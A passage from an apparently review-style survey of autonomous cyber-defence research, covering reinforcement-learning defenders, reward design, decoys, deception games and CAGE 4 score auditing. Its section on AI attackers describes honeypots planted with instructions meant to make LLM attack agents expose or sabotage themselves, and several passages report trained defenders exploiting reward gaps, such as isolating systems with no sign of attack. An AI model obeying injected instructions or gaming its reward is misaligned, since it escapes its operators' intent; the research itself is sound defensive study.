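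For each replica in turn, their agents instead simulate the next few steps with and without a restoration, assuming that every agent follows the 90% rule afterwards, and pick the option with the lower cost. In a simulation with 30 replicas, this cut the total cost from 139.3 to 127.8. With 15 replicas and a penalty of 20 instead of 1.5 for losing the whole service, it cut the cost from 311.4 to 179.3.

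With many replicas, the agents have to decide at the same time, and each has to guess what the others will do. In a simulation with 70 replicas and the higher penalty, agents that expected the others to follow the 90% rule did worse than the rule itself, scoring 591 against 413 (lower is better). Too many may have restored their replicas at once. Hammar and Li solved the problem by training a neural network to predict the other agents' choices, which brought the score below the fixed rule's.

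They also ran the method on physical servers with ten working replicas, which they subjected to cyberattacks, power outages and network failures. Replicas recovered from failure in 1.3 steps on average, or about 40 seconds, compared with 15.1 steps, or over seven minutes, under a schedule that restored each replica every 20 steps. That schedule is easy to beat because it ignores alerts. Compared with the 90% rule, which uses alerts, the agents cut the cost by about 30%, from 209 to 146.

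### Measuring resilience

A total cost does not show whether a service collapsed and recovered or ran poorly throughout. Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, therefore measure the damage in successive stretches of time. For each stretch they calculate a "resilience drop":

Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ nⱼ · cost(i, j)

Here nⱼ is the number of steps in which the attacker disrupts server j, cost(i, j) is how much that disruption harms goal i, and wᵢ is the weight of that goal. The goals are confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data correct) and availability (keeping services running). Dividing by the largest possible drop gives a number from 0 to 1.

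Suppose an attacker disrupts a web server in 30 of 100 steps, which harms availability and integrity but not confidentiality. With equal weights and costs, the resilience drop is 0.20. If availability has a weight of 0.8 and the other two goals have 0.1 each, the same attack causes a drop of 0.27.

Cadet and colleagues tested five defenders in CybORG, the simulator behind the CAGE competitions. The simulated network ran a company's payroll and had three critical servers, for logins, the database and the website. The attacker took the shortest path to them. Over 100 runs, a defender that only monitored the network averaged 964 disruptions, and a scripted one that restored suspicious machines averaged 837. An agent trained with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning method, cut this to 99. Forcing the trained agent to choose a recovery action whenever it found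 signs of compromise reduced the average to 29, and having it set up decoys in quiet periods reduced it to 2.

Cadet and colleagues conclude that hardening the network (here, placing decoys) and recovering promptly are both critical. The ranking was the same across five network layouts, which supports their conclusion. But the researchers imposed prompt recovery as a rule, so the experiment is better evidence that the rule works than that agents will discover it on their own. The scripted defender's poor result also shows that restoring machines achieves little if the attacker still reaches a critical server.

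The resilience drop has a serious gap, because it counts the attacker's disruptions but not the defender's. An agent that kept all three servers permanently under repair could have a resilience drop of zero even though nobody would get paid. The training reward, unlike the resilience drop, included a penalty of 1 for each restoration, compared with 10 for a disruption.

Counting disruptions can also exaggerate the harm. Ligo and colleagues describe a simulated attack that halved the performance of a military system but had no significant effect on the mission, as measured by the number of flights, among other things. C and L should reflect the loss to the mission, which may be much smaller than the loss of computing.

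### What the reward teaches

Designers build their own estimates of C and L into the training rewards. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis found in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (2026) that popular simulators set these values rather arbitrarily. Yawning Titan, a simple network simulator, gives a penalty of 10 for isolating a machine and 1 for restoring it, without a clear justification. In CAGE 2, the penalty for a restoration is the same as for leaving an intruder on an ordinary user's computer for ten steps. This gives the agent a reason to neglect those computers, although the attacker starts there.

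Bates and colleagues compared detailed rewards with much simpler ones. One simple reward gave the agent a point for each step with no compromised machines and nothing otherwise. They trained 25 agents for each reward and setting, and recorded the highest number of machines compromised at any moment during each step. Most simulators check only at the end of the step, so they miss a machine that the attacker takes and the agent immediately restores.

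On Yawning Titan networks of 2 to 50 machines, agents trained with the simple reward averaged 2.7 compromised machines, compared with 6.2 for agents trained with a detailed reward. Subtracting a point whenever every machine was compromised lowered the simple reward's average to 2.0. Using that penalty alone gave the worst average, 10.3, because every outcome short of total compromise then scores the same.

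In CAGE 2, agents trained with the simple reward still did slightly better on average, with 1.29 compromised machines against 1.41 for those trained with the standard reward. In a 100-step run, agents with the standard reward made about 86 restorations, mostly on the company's more important "enterprise" machines. Agents with the simple reward made 66, nearly all on users' computers, which kept most intruders from going further.

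But attackers disrupted the operational server, their final target, 0.28 times per run under the simple reward and 0.03 times under the standard CAGE 2 reward. The worst 5% of results were also worse under the simple reward, with 3.1 compromised machines compared with 2.0. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards give lower-risk policies, but these figures support that only for Yawning Titan. An owner who cares most about the operational server would do better with the standard CAGE 2 reward.

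They also report that simple rewards can lead agents to restore machines sparingly even without a penalty for restoring. In CAGE 2, agents with the simple reward made 66 restorations in 100 steps, which may not count as sparing. In Yawning Titan, when the attacker moved first in each step, they restored a machine in all 100 steps. Leaving the penalty C out of the reward may be reasonable if its value would be a guess, but then something else has to limit how often the agent takes machines out of service.

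### Changing an agent's priorities without retraining

An organisation's priorities may change during an attack, when there is no time to train another agent. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, keep the trained policy and mix it with a second policy that favours actions serving a chosen goal. The probability of each action becomes

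(1 − α) × trained policy + α × goal policy,

where the operator can set α anywhere from 0 to 1. If the trained policy gives a 2% chance to restoring the database server and the goal policy gives 40%, an α of 0.5 makes it 21%.

The goal policy scores each action by its immediate effect on the servers that matter for that goal. For confidentiality, it favours removing intruders from the login and database servers. For availability, killing a malicious process may be better than restoring the machine because the machine stays online. However, the agent must first monitor the machine to find the process.

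Mujtaba and colleagues tested this in a version of CAGE 2 whose reward left out the login, database and web servers, so the trained agent had no reason to protect them. They also tried an adaptive version, which sets α to 1 when the attacker has disrupted a server that matters for the goal and to 0 otherwise. For comparison, they retrained agents with a bonus for serving the goal. The table shows their results for availability against an attacker who targets the three servers. A resilience drop closer to zero means better protection of those servers, and a reward closer to zero means better protection of the rest of the network.

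| Defender | Resilience drop, 16 machines | Reward, 16 machines | Resilience drop, 46 machines | Reward, 46 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | 0.61 | −3,199 | 0.56 | −8,343 |
| Trained policy alone | 0.61 | −588 | 0.59 | −2,102 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 0.15 | −1,947 | 0.14 | −11,627 |
| Goal policy alone (α = 1) | 0.09 | −5,492 | 0.08 | −29,726 |
| Adaptive | 0.08 | −1,842 | 0.08 | −11,206 |
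| Retrained with a bonus | 0.01 | −1,146 | 0.48 | −2,974 |

Mixing the policies clearly protected the three servers but greatly lowered the reward. On the larger network, even the equal mix and the adaptive version earned a worse reward than a defender that only watched. One possible reason is that an attacker driven off the three servers goes on to break into other machines, and only those machines count towards the reward. Protecting confidentiality lowered the reward less. On the small network, an equal mix cut the resilience drop from 0.61 to 0.29 while the reward fell from −588 to −991.

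Retraining gave the best protection on the small network but largely failed on the larger one, perhaps because the agent earned the bonus too rarely, among so many machines and actions, to learn from it. Mixing is therefore useful when priorities change suddenly or retraining fails, as long as the operator knows what the agent will stop protecting. But the adaptive version changes policy only in the step after a disruption, so the attacker always gets at least one success.

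### When recovery is physical

Removing an intruder from a vehicle's systems may still leave the vehicle driving to the wrong place. In *Towards autonomous cyber-defence*, Cheah, Stone and colleagues simulated a military convoy in which an automated truck follows a crewed lead truck. Their defence system, Co-Decyber, places small groups of agents on the lead truck's electronic modules. An attacker hijacks one module, such as the media system, and sends false positions to the navigation system, so the lead truck leaves its route and the automated truck follows.

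Isolating the hijacked module stops the false messages, but the navigation system still has the wrong position. Its filter rejects any new position too far from its current estimate, so it now rejects the correct ones. The agents have to isolate the module and then reset the navigation system. If they reset it first, the false messages could corrupt the position again.

Cheah and colleagues based the reward on the mission. A truck earned 5 for arriving on time with its cargo, 4 for arriving late with it, 2 for arriving without it and 0 for not arriving. They used two agents, one that could isolate modules and one that could reset the navigation system. Together the agents earned the full 5 in most cases, including attacks from different parts of the truck. But when the attack came from one of the two satellite-positioning modules, the first agent isolated a distance sensor instead, and the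 truck scored 0.

The successful policies were also cruder than their scores suggest. The isolating agent cut off the media system even when there was no sign of an attack, and the other agent reset the navigation system whatever it observed. Cheah and colleagues had noticed this tendency early in training and called it "pre-blocking". They tried to reduce it with more varied training data and more information for the agents. It persisted because the reward has no penalty for turning off the media system, so C is zero and the threshold for isolating that system is 0%. The researchers plan to add a reward for keeping the truck's systems available.

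Detection time matters more here than on an office network because the truck strays further the longer the false messages go unnoticed. In the simulation, a large enough diversion could lead to the theft of the cargo. Resetting the navigation system corrects the estimated position, but the truck still has to drive back to its route. Slowing down or stopping might limit the diversion while the agents work out which position is right, but Cheah and colleagues leave control of the truck's speed and brakes to future work.

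## How can an agent deceive an attacker?

Deception influences what an intruder does next by feeding them false information that wastes their time, exposes them or leads them to the wrong target. Isolation and restoration, by contrast, limit an intrusion that has already happened.

### Decoys and moving targets

A decoy can be a service, a machine or a credential. A decoy service is a program on a working machine that imitates, say, a vulnerable web server. A decoy machine, or honeypot, is an entire fake computer. A decoy credential is a fake password or key that sets off an alarm when someone tries it.

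All three can give early warning with few false alarms, because ordinary users have no reason to touch them. In the earlier network of 20,000 machines, 100 of them compromised, only 18% of the machines the detector flagged were compromised. Suppose instead that intruders on half of the compromised machines touch a decoy, and that one clean machine in 10,000 does so by accident. The decoys then flag 50 compromised machines and about 2 clean ones, so about 96% of the flagged machines are compromised. Adding more decoys brings the warning sooner. An intruder who tries five machines at random has a 39% chance of hitting a decoy if 5 of 55 machines are fake, and a 97% chance if 50 of 100 are.

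A defender can also give false responses to the scans an intruder usually runs before attacking to learn which machines exist and what software they use. These responses can make empty addresses look occupied or show the wrong software, so the intruder loses time preparing attacks that cannot work. *Perry* (Singer, Saquib and colleagues, 2025) tested a related trick on networks of virtual machines. Leaking a false map of the network slowed an attacker who already knew some of the layout by 54.5% on average.

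Moving target defence changes the real system instead, often its addresses. If a server is at one of 256 addresses, an intruder who tries them in turn needs 128.5 attempts on average. Moving the server to a random address after every attempt only roughly doubles the average, to 256. The gain is much larger against an intruder who has already found the server and would otherwise need one attempt to return. Each move also risks cutting off legitimate users until they receive the new address, as in the water-tank network. Moving a server therefore makes sense mainly when an intruder has probably found it.

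### The deception game

An attacker who suspects deception will take it into account. *Deception by Design* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2015) models this as a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends a message, and the other sees only the message before acting. The defender knows which machines are honeypots and presents each one as real or fake, truthfully or not. The attacker sees how a machine is presented, estimates the chance that it is a honeypot, and attacks or withdraws.

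Let h be that chance, G the attacker's net gain from attacking a real machine, and K the loss from attacking a honeypot. Attacking is worthwhile on average when

(1 − h)G > hK, or equivalently h < G/(G + K).

If G is 2 and K is 3, the attacker should attack only when h is below 40%. The two players have opposite interests, and honest labels would direct the attacker to the real machines. Complete honesty therefore cannot be an equilibrium, a state in which neither player gains by changing strategy. In the simplest equilibria, the defender presents every machine the same way, and the attacker ignores the labels and relies on the share of honeypots. In Pawlick and Zhu's example, the defender's payoff jumps when that share rises from 40% to 41%, because the attacker stops attacking. The change would probably be more gradual on a real network, where attackers do not know the exact share.

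Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, give the attacker an imperfect detector. It raises an alarm for a share β of falsely presented machines and a share α of honestly presented ones. If the defender presents every machine as real, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a machine with an alarm is a honeypot:

βh / (βh + α(1 − h)).

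Suppose 30 of 100 machines are honeypots, and the attacker's detector flags 80% of honeypots (β) and 10% of real machines (α). An alarm raises the chance that a machine is a honeypot from 30% to 77%, and no alarm lowers it to 9%. Without the detector, the attacker would attack all 100 machines, since 30% is below the 40% threshold. With it, the attacker avoids 24 honeypots but also 7 real machines that set off false alarms. Pawlick and Zhu found that a defender can sometimes benefit when attackers learn to detect honeypots, and false alarms like these are one possible reason.

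Presenting every machine the same way may no longer be the defender's best strategy once the attacker has a detector. In some cases, the only equilibria left are ones in which the players randomise, and the defender tells the truth some of the time. Pawlick and colleagues proved that a detector that catches more lies makes the defender more honest than one that raises fewer false alarms.

### Where and when to place a decoy

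A learning agent can place decoys according to its estimate of where the intruder is and what they will try next, whereas fixed decoys stay where an administrator put them. Suppose the agent has one decoy left and assigns a 60% chance to the database server being the next target and a 30% chance to the mail server. If a well-placed decoy would prevent 10 units of harm at the database server and 4 at the mail server, the expected reductions in harm are 6 and 1.2 units, so the agent should place the decoy near the database server.

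The agent can also place a decoy on much weaker evidence than it needs to isolate the laptop. If an unused decoy wastes 0.1 units and a successful one prevents a loss of 9, the threshold C/(C + L) is about 1%, compared with 10% for isolation. The agent should therefore place decoys early, before the intruder has chosen a target. It should also vary their location, because an attacker who notices that they are always beside the most valuable server can avoid them.

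Singer and colleagues compared fixed decoys with defences that react to an attacker, using virtual copies of networks, including one modelled on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. Fixed decoys delayed attackers but rarely stopped them, because the attackers had time to explore every route. Defences that responded when an attacker touched a decoy, for example by restoring the machine the attacker was using, stopped many attackers. One set of fixed decoys caused a 49% delay for an attacker that imitated the Equifax intruders, but only a 2.5% delay for one that knew the network's layout. The second attacker touched decoys only after it had stolen all the data.

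On another network, modelled on the one in the Colonial Pipeline attack, concentrating decoys around the industrial controls slowed a knowledgeable attacker by a factor of 3.2 but left less important machines within reach. These defenders followed hand-written rules, so the experiments support reacting and placing decoys carefully but do not show that an agent would learn to do either.

An agent can also learn what to do once an intruder is inside a honeypot. *Adaptive Honeypot Engagement through Reinforcement Learning of Semi-Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to keep the intruder engaged so that they reveal what they do after a break-in.

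### What two trained defenders did

In CAGE 2, the defender could place decoy services on working machines. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) analysed 9,000 runs each of the entries from CardiffUni and Mindrake, which came first and third. Decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have immediately given the attacker administrator control of a machine. Often, though, more exploits succeeded that gave only an ordinary user's access.

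Mindrake relied mainly on decoys. CardiffUni relied more on checking machines and on "remove", an action that evicts an intruder who does not yet have administrator control. About 56% of CardiffUni's actions were removals, but only 0.26% were removals on machines where they could work. For both defenders, the intruder had only user access in about 65–70% of restorations, so removal would have worked without the penalty for restoring.

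Wasted removals may have done little harm, because they carried no penalty and the defenders mostly chose the action they used most when they had no successful exploit to deal with. CardiffUni narrowly beat Mindrake in all six tests against active attackers, so these counts do not show that relying on decoys is the better strategy. The simulation also favoured decoys, because running them carried no penalty and the scripted attackers tended to repeat a failed attack on the same service. In CAGE 4, the attacker can check whether a service is a decoy.

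### Human attackers

In the Tularosa study, the largest controlled experiment on human attackers, professional red teamers (people hired to test security by attacking it) spent a day trying to break into a simulated company network. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*. Everyone had 50 real machines to attack, and about half also faced 50 decoys, which answered scans but could not be broken into. The experimenters warned some participants in each group that there might be deception on the network.

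| Condition | Participants | Successful exploits reported, average | Alerts for EternalBlue attacks on real machines, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.87 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.82 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.90 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.87 |

EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, worked on several of the machines. Decoys clearly slowed the participants down, most of all when combined with the warning. The warning alone had no statistically significant effect. Everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine, but this is unsurprising because a scan of a network that is half decoys will almost certainly touch one.

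In the groups with decoys, 52% of the commands that included an address used a decoy's address. Half of the machines were decoys, so this is about what random choice would produce. The decoys seem to have worked because participants could not tell them apart from real machines, rather than because they looked more tempting. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that participant also mistook several real machines for decoys, reporting that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot".

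Among participants who faced decoys, those who had received the warning touched their first decoy after 12 minutes on average, compared with 21 minutes for those who had not. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the warned participants were hunting for the deception. Only 11 warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 unwarned participants. The researchers interpret this as a sign of slower progress, but it could also mean that some participants avoided suspicious machines. The participants also had only one day, though over half said that such a job usually takes a week or more, and they faced no real consequences for being caught.

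Later studies are smaller. *Rouxii* (Cordeiro, Mongardini and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) reports a questionnaire study with 47 participants, in which deception reduced the chance of identifying a true security risk by about 22%. *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (2025) describes three two-day experiments on a simulated business network, with 19, 20 and 22 skilled participants. Only the first and third groups faced triggers designed to exploit decision-making biases. The groups took part months apart, so differences between them could also reflect who signed up.

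### AI attackers

AI attackers are agents that use a large language model to read what a system returns and decide what to try next. The first honeypots for them appeared in late 2024 and contained instructions meant to make the attacker expose or sabotage itself. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist such instructions. More recent defences rely mainly on false information.

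Singer and colleagues found that the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet directed 88–92% of its commands at decoys. It stole data in 2 of 10 runs without deception and in none of the 10 runs with each defence. This difference is too small to show that decoys prevented theft.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that fixed deception influenced, on average, less than 20% of the first 20 steps taken by newer attacking models. The paper's system instead uses a small trained language model to invent new files, passwords and services as the attacker explores. It was tested on 15 web applications against four attacking models. None of the 60 combinations led to a break-in on the real target, even with three attempts each.

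*AgentTrap* (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) had less success with fake responses that adapted to the attacker's behaviour. Eight attack agents, each with two models, broke into the real target in 46 of 48 runs without the defence and 38 of 48 with it. Two of the agents accounted for six of the eight prevented break-ins. Both systems left the real weakness reachable, so they worked only as long as the attacker preferred the decoy.

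*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses fake pages and credentials to catch attackers. A language model plans these before any attack, after reading the application's source code. If a visitor uses one of them, or attacks a part of the site the model marked as risky, a router sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application. On 40 tasks based on serious flaws in real web software, the defence cut Claude Opus 4.8's successes from 26 to 5. Against ARTEX, an attack program that criminals and spies have used in real intrusions, it cut successes from 20 to 0, though only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. On 20 new tasks, it cut successes from 15 to 0.

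ARTEX's exploits still worked on the isolated copy in 14 of the 40 tasks and 12 of the 20 new ones, which is good evidence that the defence diverted working attacks. But each attacker had a separate connection, so the router never had to identify which requests came from the same attacker. An attacker who changed identity would be treated as a new visitor. Roh and colleagues did not test whether blocking suspicious visitors instead would have worked as well.

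*Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the effect of deception from that of ordinary repairs. A small language model attacked a simulated records service that leaked a working key, and it stole the records in all 20 runs. Closing the leak reduced this to none of 20, and so did replacing the real key with a fake one. The fake key prevented no more thefts than closing the leak, but it exposed the attacker in 19 of 20 runs, and the service then cut off the attacker's access. In an earlier test, with one run for each of two decoy set-ups, another small model ignored all the decoys and used the real leak. An agent should therefore put bait where an attacker has to look, and still fix any weakness it knows about.

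### Upkeep, friendly users and recognition

A decoy needs to look real, but a more convincing one usually lets the intruder do more, which makes misuse more likely. Bridges, Muñoz and Henriksson (2025), in *SoK*, call this a long-standing paradox of honeypot design. Claypoole and colleagues note that organisations often run decoys on separate machines to protect their working systems, which adds to the cost. Decoys also need updates, but a survey cited by Cordeiro and colleagues identified 7,605 honeypots on the internet, 27% of which had not been updated for 31 months.

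Legitimate software can also use decoys by mistake. In one of Ghifiardi's tests, a legitimate AI agent had the correct key but chose the fake one, and the service cut it off. As more organisations use AI agents, touching a decoy may become weaker evidence of an attack. Ghifiardi's service cut clients off for only 15 minutes, which limits the harm from a mistake. Roh and colleagues' router never moves a visitor back to the real application, so a misclassified customer would keep using a fake one. The router never misclassified the program they used to imitate ordinary browsing, but that program only followed links and did not log in, search or upload anything.

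Decoys lose much of their value once an attacker can recognise them. Cordeiro and colleagues tested AI attackers on common open-source honeypots. The attackers identified 19% of the honeypots without help and 97% when their instructions explained the signs of a honeypot. They mistook the real service for a honeypot in only 0.7% of cases. The signs appeared about equally often with and without the explanation, but without it the attackers rarely interpreted them correctly.

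The warning in the Tularosa study was vague, and participants who faced decoys made less progress after receiving it. The attackers in Cordeiro and colleagues' study, by contrast, knew exactly what to look for. A defender may therefore gain from announcing that a network contains decoys, as long as attackers cannot learn what the decoys look like.

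## How well do trained defenders perform, and what do their scores measure?

Researchers compare trained defenders mainly by their scores in the CAGE challenges, which run in the CybORG simulator. In CAGE 4, the fourth challenge, the two defenders that other researchers use most for comparison lose only 2–3% as many points as a defender that does nothing. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) reproduced both scores and found that the scores partly reflect an undocumented penalty, random variation, and how an agent's software handles orders it cannot yet carry out.

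### From CAGE 2 to CAGE 4

The Technical Cooperation Program, a partnership between the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, supports the CAGE challenges. CAGE 2, from 2022, has a network of 13 machines, including the defender's own, in three sections called subnets. A single blue agent must keep the attacker away from a critical server. One scripted attacker, B-line, takes the fastest route to that server, while another, Meander, works through one subnet at a time. The network is the same in every run and every action takes one step, so an agent can do well by memorising which machine is which.

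CAGE 4, from 2024, makes memorising much harder. It has two deployed military networks, A and B, each with two security zones, and a headquarters network with three subnets. One blue agent defends each zone and a fifth defends the headquarters. The attacker starts in a contractor's network that nobody defends, and can later attack several subnets at once. At the start of each run, the simulator gives every subnet one to six servers and three to ten user machines.

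Each blue agent sees only its own part of the network, and its alerts include false alarms and miss some attacks. It can send the other agents only eight-bit messages, and its actions take different amounts of time.

| Action | Steps | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 1 | Collects alerts; the default when an agent does nothing else |
| Analyse | 2 | Looks for malware on one machine |
| Deploy decoy | 2 | Sets up a fake service that raises an alert when the attacker finds or attacks it |
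| Remove | 3 | Tries to destroy the attacker's processes and files |
| Restore | 5 | Returns the machine to a known clean state |
| Block or allow traffic | 1 | Closes or opens the connection to another zone |

A run lasts 500 steps and has three mission phases. The team loses points when green agents cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes an action that disrupts operations. The penalties are heavier in Network A's operational zone during the second phase and in Network B's during the third.

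The organisers ranked 14 entries by average total reward over 100 runs against one scripted attacker. The winner scored −113.81 and the runner-up −118.46. A defender that does nothing scores about −6,593.

### Three designs

*Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) describes KEEP, an agent that handles a changing number of machines by treating the computer network as a graph. Each machine is a node, linked to the machines it communicates with. A first layer combines each machine's data with its neighbours' data, and a second layer repeats this, so the result reflects machines up to two links away. KEEP then adds a summary of the whole graph, so it can weigh a problem on one machine against problems elsewhere. Finally, the same small neural network scores every possible action on every machine. A new machine only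 adds more scores, so the agent does not need retraining.

King and colleagues trained five copies separately with PPO, one for each blue agent. The copy with the largest area to defend learned to analyse machines more often, while the other four concentrated on blocking and allowing traffic. KEEP came fifth with a score of −193.68, the best of any entry that did not rely on hand-written rules. According to the organisers, most other entries that used multi-agent learning did worse because they could not adapt to the random networks.

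H-MARL divides each decision into two levels. A master policy chooses a type of task, such as recovering machines, and a sub-policy trained for that task chooses the action. The Meta version learns the master policy, while the Expert version replaces it with a hand-written rule. Expert's published score is −129.53 and Meta's is −181.62, so some human knowledge seems to help here. Expert appeared after the competition, but its score would have placed third.

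*ACDZero* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a defender using tree search, a method used in chess programs that looks ahead through possible sequences of actions and concentrates on the promising ones. During training, the agent runs 16 simulated look-aheads before each action, using a learned model to predict what would happen, and trains a policy to imitate the choices the search favours. After training, the agent uses only this policy, so it gets some of the benefit of the search without the delay. Its published score is −150.03.

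Published scores for the same basic method can differ greatly. Li and colleagues report −597 for PPO with a fixed list of inputs, but *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) reports −2,825. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues trained for 50,000 runs and Dudman and Bull for about 2,000.

### What goes into a score

Rice and colleagues audited KEEP and H-MARL Expert because they are the only two CAGE 4 defenders with public code and trained networks. Each defender's published score fell within the range of scores from the researchers' repeated tests. The lower rows of the table come from separate sets of 100 runs, in which the two defenders faced the same starting conditions.

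| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | −193.68 | −129.53 |
| Reproduced score | −191.34 | −131.34 |
| 95% interval for the reproduced score | −202.61 to −180.07 | −140.61 to −122.08 |
| Score in the direct comparison | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Points lost to the charge for Restore | 77.46 (41.4%) | 37.20 (27.3%) |
| Score without the check for busy agents | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Score against a more damaging attacker | −1,115.65 | −842.76 |

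The check for busy agents matters because an agent cannot start a new action until it finishes its current one, such as restoring a machine. Under the challenge's instructions, agents should wait, but CybORG does not enforce this. If an agent sends another order too early, the simulator discards it without an error message and records that the agent slept. The maintainers say this is intended. The observation described in the instructions does not include whether the agent is busy, so an agent that relies on it has to keep track of the time itself.

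The simulator also deducts one point for every Restore order, even if it discards the order, and the instructions' reward tables do not include this penalty. In one test, four Restore orders sent to an agent that was already restoring a machine lowered the score by four points and had no other effect.

KEEP and H-MARL avoid wasted orders because their own software checks whether an agent is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost 99.58 more points per run and H-MARL lost 145.98 more. H-MARL's loss more than doubled even though its agents carried out exactly the same actions at every step of all 100 runs.

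Dudman and Bull had noticed the discarded orders earlier and made their agents wait. Others may not have noticed. Rice and colleagues point to a language-model defender that kept sending orders while its agents were busy.

The problem also affects tests of human control. Rice and colleagues wrote a program to stand in for a human supervisor. It could see which machines were compromised and ordered the agents to restore them. When it sent orders immediately, only 60.5% took effect with KEEP and 35.8% with H-MARL. The others failed mostly because the agents were busy. When it waited for an agent to be free, about 99% took effect with both.

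Against the more damaging attacker, the supervisor at first seemed to recover 48.7% of KEEP's extra loss but only 14.0% of H-MARL's, suggesting that KEEP was easier to supervise. With properly timed orders, it recovered 67.3% and 58.7%, and the difference was too uncertain to show that either defender was easier to supervise. Researchers who ignored the discarded orders could wrongly conclude that supervision does little good.

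The defender loses one point for each Restore order, which a comment in the code describes as a penalty for the machine's downtime. Some penalty for restoring machines freely is reasonable, but this one makes up 41.4% of KEEP's loss, so a large part of the score depends on the size the designers chose for it. KEEP sends about 77 Restore orders per run and H-MARL about 37, and that difference accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between them.

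### Luck in testing and training

KEEP picks each action at random, using probabilities set by its policy. The CAGE 4 test program fixes the random numbers that set up the network but not those KEEP uses to pick actions, so the same agent gets a different score on each run. Rice and colleagues attribute 88.9% of the variation between KEEP's runs to its own random choices. An average over 100 runs has a standard error of about 6.3 points, and two such averages for the same trained agent differed by as much as 14.9 points. The gap between first and second place in the competition was 4.65 points. If those two entries vary as much as KEEP does, their order could easily have been reversed.

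Removing the randomness does not solve the problem, because KEEP scored −552.22, almost three times its usual loss, when it always took its most probable action. Perhaps it kept repeating an unhelpful action when the alerts stayed the same. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how each agent picks its actions, which the leaderboard does not include.

Scores also vary between agents trained the same way. Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's released training program used only one network layout and learned from only 5 of every 25 runs it generated. They changed the program to use fresh layouts and generate only the five runs it would learn from, then trained three agents from scratch. These scored −189.97, −218.71 and −316.72. The first matched the released KEEP, but the third lost over 60% more points. Two of the three were still improving when training stopped, so more training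 might have narrowed the gap. Even so, KEEP's published score comes from one trained network and may not be typical of its method.

A defender's recovery precision is the share of its recovery actions that are correct, but researchers can define "correct" in different ways. The attacker was present on the machine for 45.6% of KEEP's Restores. If a Restore counts as correct whenever there has been an alert about the machine since its last recovery, the figure rises to 71.6%. Li and colleagues report 71% for ACDZero and 61% for KEEP without saying how they decided which recoveries were correct, so readers can't tell from those figures which agent is better at finding infected machines.

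### Which comparisons survive?

Random variation of a few points cannot explain the large differences in score, such as the gap between KEEP at −191 and a defender that does nothing at −6,593. The winner's lead of about 80 points over KEEP also looks too large to be luck in testing, although none of the four teams above KEEP released code that would let others check.

H-MARL scores higher than KEEP, but the difference is little evidence of which one limits an ordinary attack better. Without the penalty for Restore, the gap shrinks from 50.89 points to about 10.6, less than the largest difference between two tests of the same KEEP network. This only recalculates the existing scores, and both agents might have learned to restore more often if they had trained without the penalty.

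The results against the more damaging attacker are better evidence for H-MARL. Rice and colleagues designed this attacker to gain administrator control faster, return to machines it already holds and spend more of its time disrupting services. H-MARL leads KEEP by 273 points against it, and the charge explains only about 33 of those points. Repeated tests of the same agent against this attacker differed by at most 89 points, so H-MARL probably limits serious damage better than KEEP. A score against one attacker is a poor guide to the score against another, since both defenders lost about six times as much against this attacker as against the standard one.

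ACDZero's advantage over KEEP is plausible but unproven. The gap of 43.65 points is larger than the variation between tests. Li and colleagues call this a 29.2% improvement, although it is about 22.5% of KEEP's loss. They report the same score for KEEP as the leaderboard, but with a standard deviation of 21.07, whereas Rice and colleagues measured between 49.40 and 83.33. Li and colleagues also report exactly the same average and standard deviation for ACDZero without tree search as for KEEP. They do not explain this match or report how many Restores either agent used. Someone needs to test both agents together.

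Scores for another design, HC-MARL, are even harder to interpret. Its two versions scored −131.6 and −146.2, but they used seven blue agents instead of the usual five. The paper compares them with H-MARL Meta but not with the stronger H-MARL Expert. It also reports about 230 Restores per run in separate trials of the −146.2 version. At one point each, the penalties for those Restores would total about 230 points, more than the version's total reported loss, so its score may not include them.

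Rice and colleagues examined five published tables of CAGE 4 results, including the leaderboard, and found that none gave all the information needed for a fair comparison. They list this information as the exact trained network, the sampling method and its spread, what the score counted, and the attacker.

### A slower attacker and a different network

A defender can also do well in a competition because it has learned how the competition's attackers behave. King and colleagues tested this with CardiffUni, the winner of CAGE 2. They gave the two standard attackers a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn and changed nothing else. A human intruder who stops to read or think might look much the same. In the worst case, CardiffUni's score fell by 1,982%, meaning it lost about 21 times as many points as before.

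The CardiffUni agent has one policy for the B-line attacker, another for the Meander attacker, and a hand-written rule for choosing between them. When Meander slowed down, the agent chose the B-line policy. A graph-based agent from King and colleagues, which uses a single policy for both attackers, scored about as well or better when they slowed down, and lost half as many points against B-line as before.

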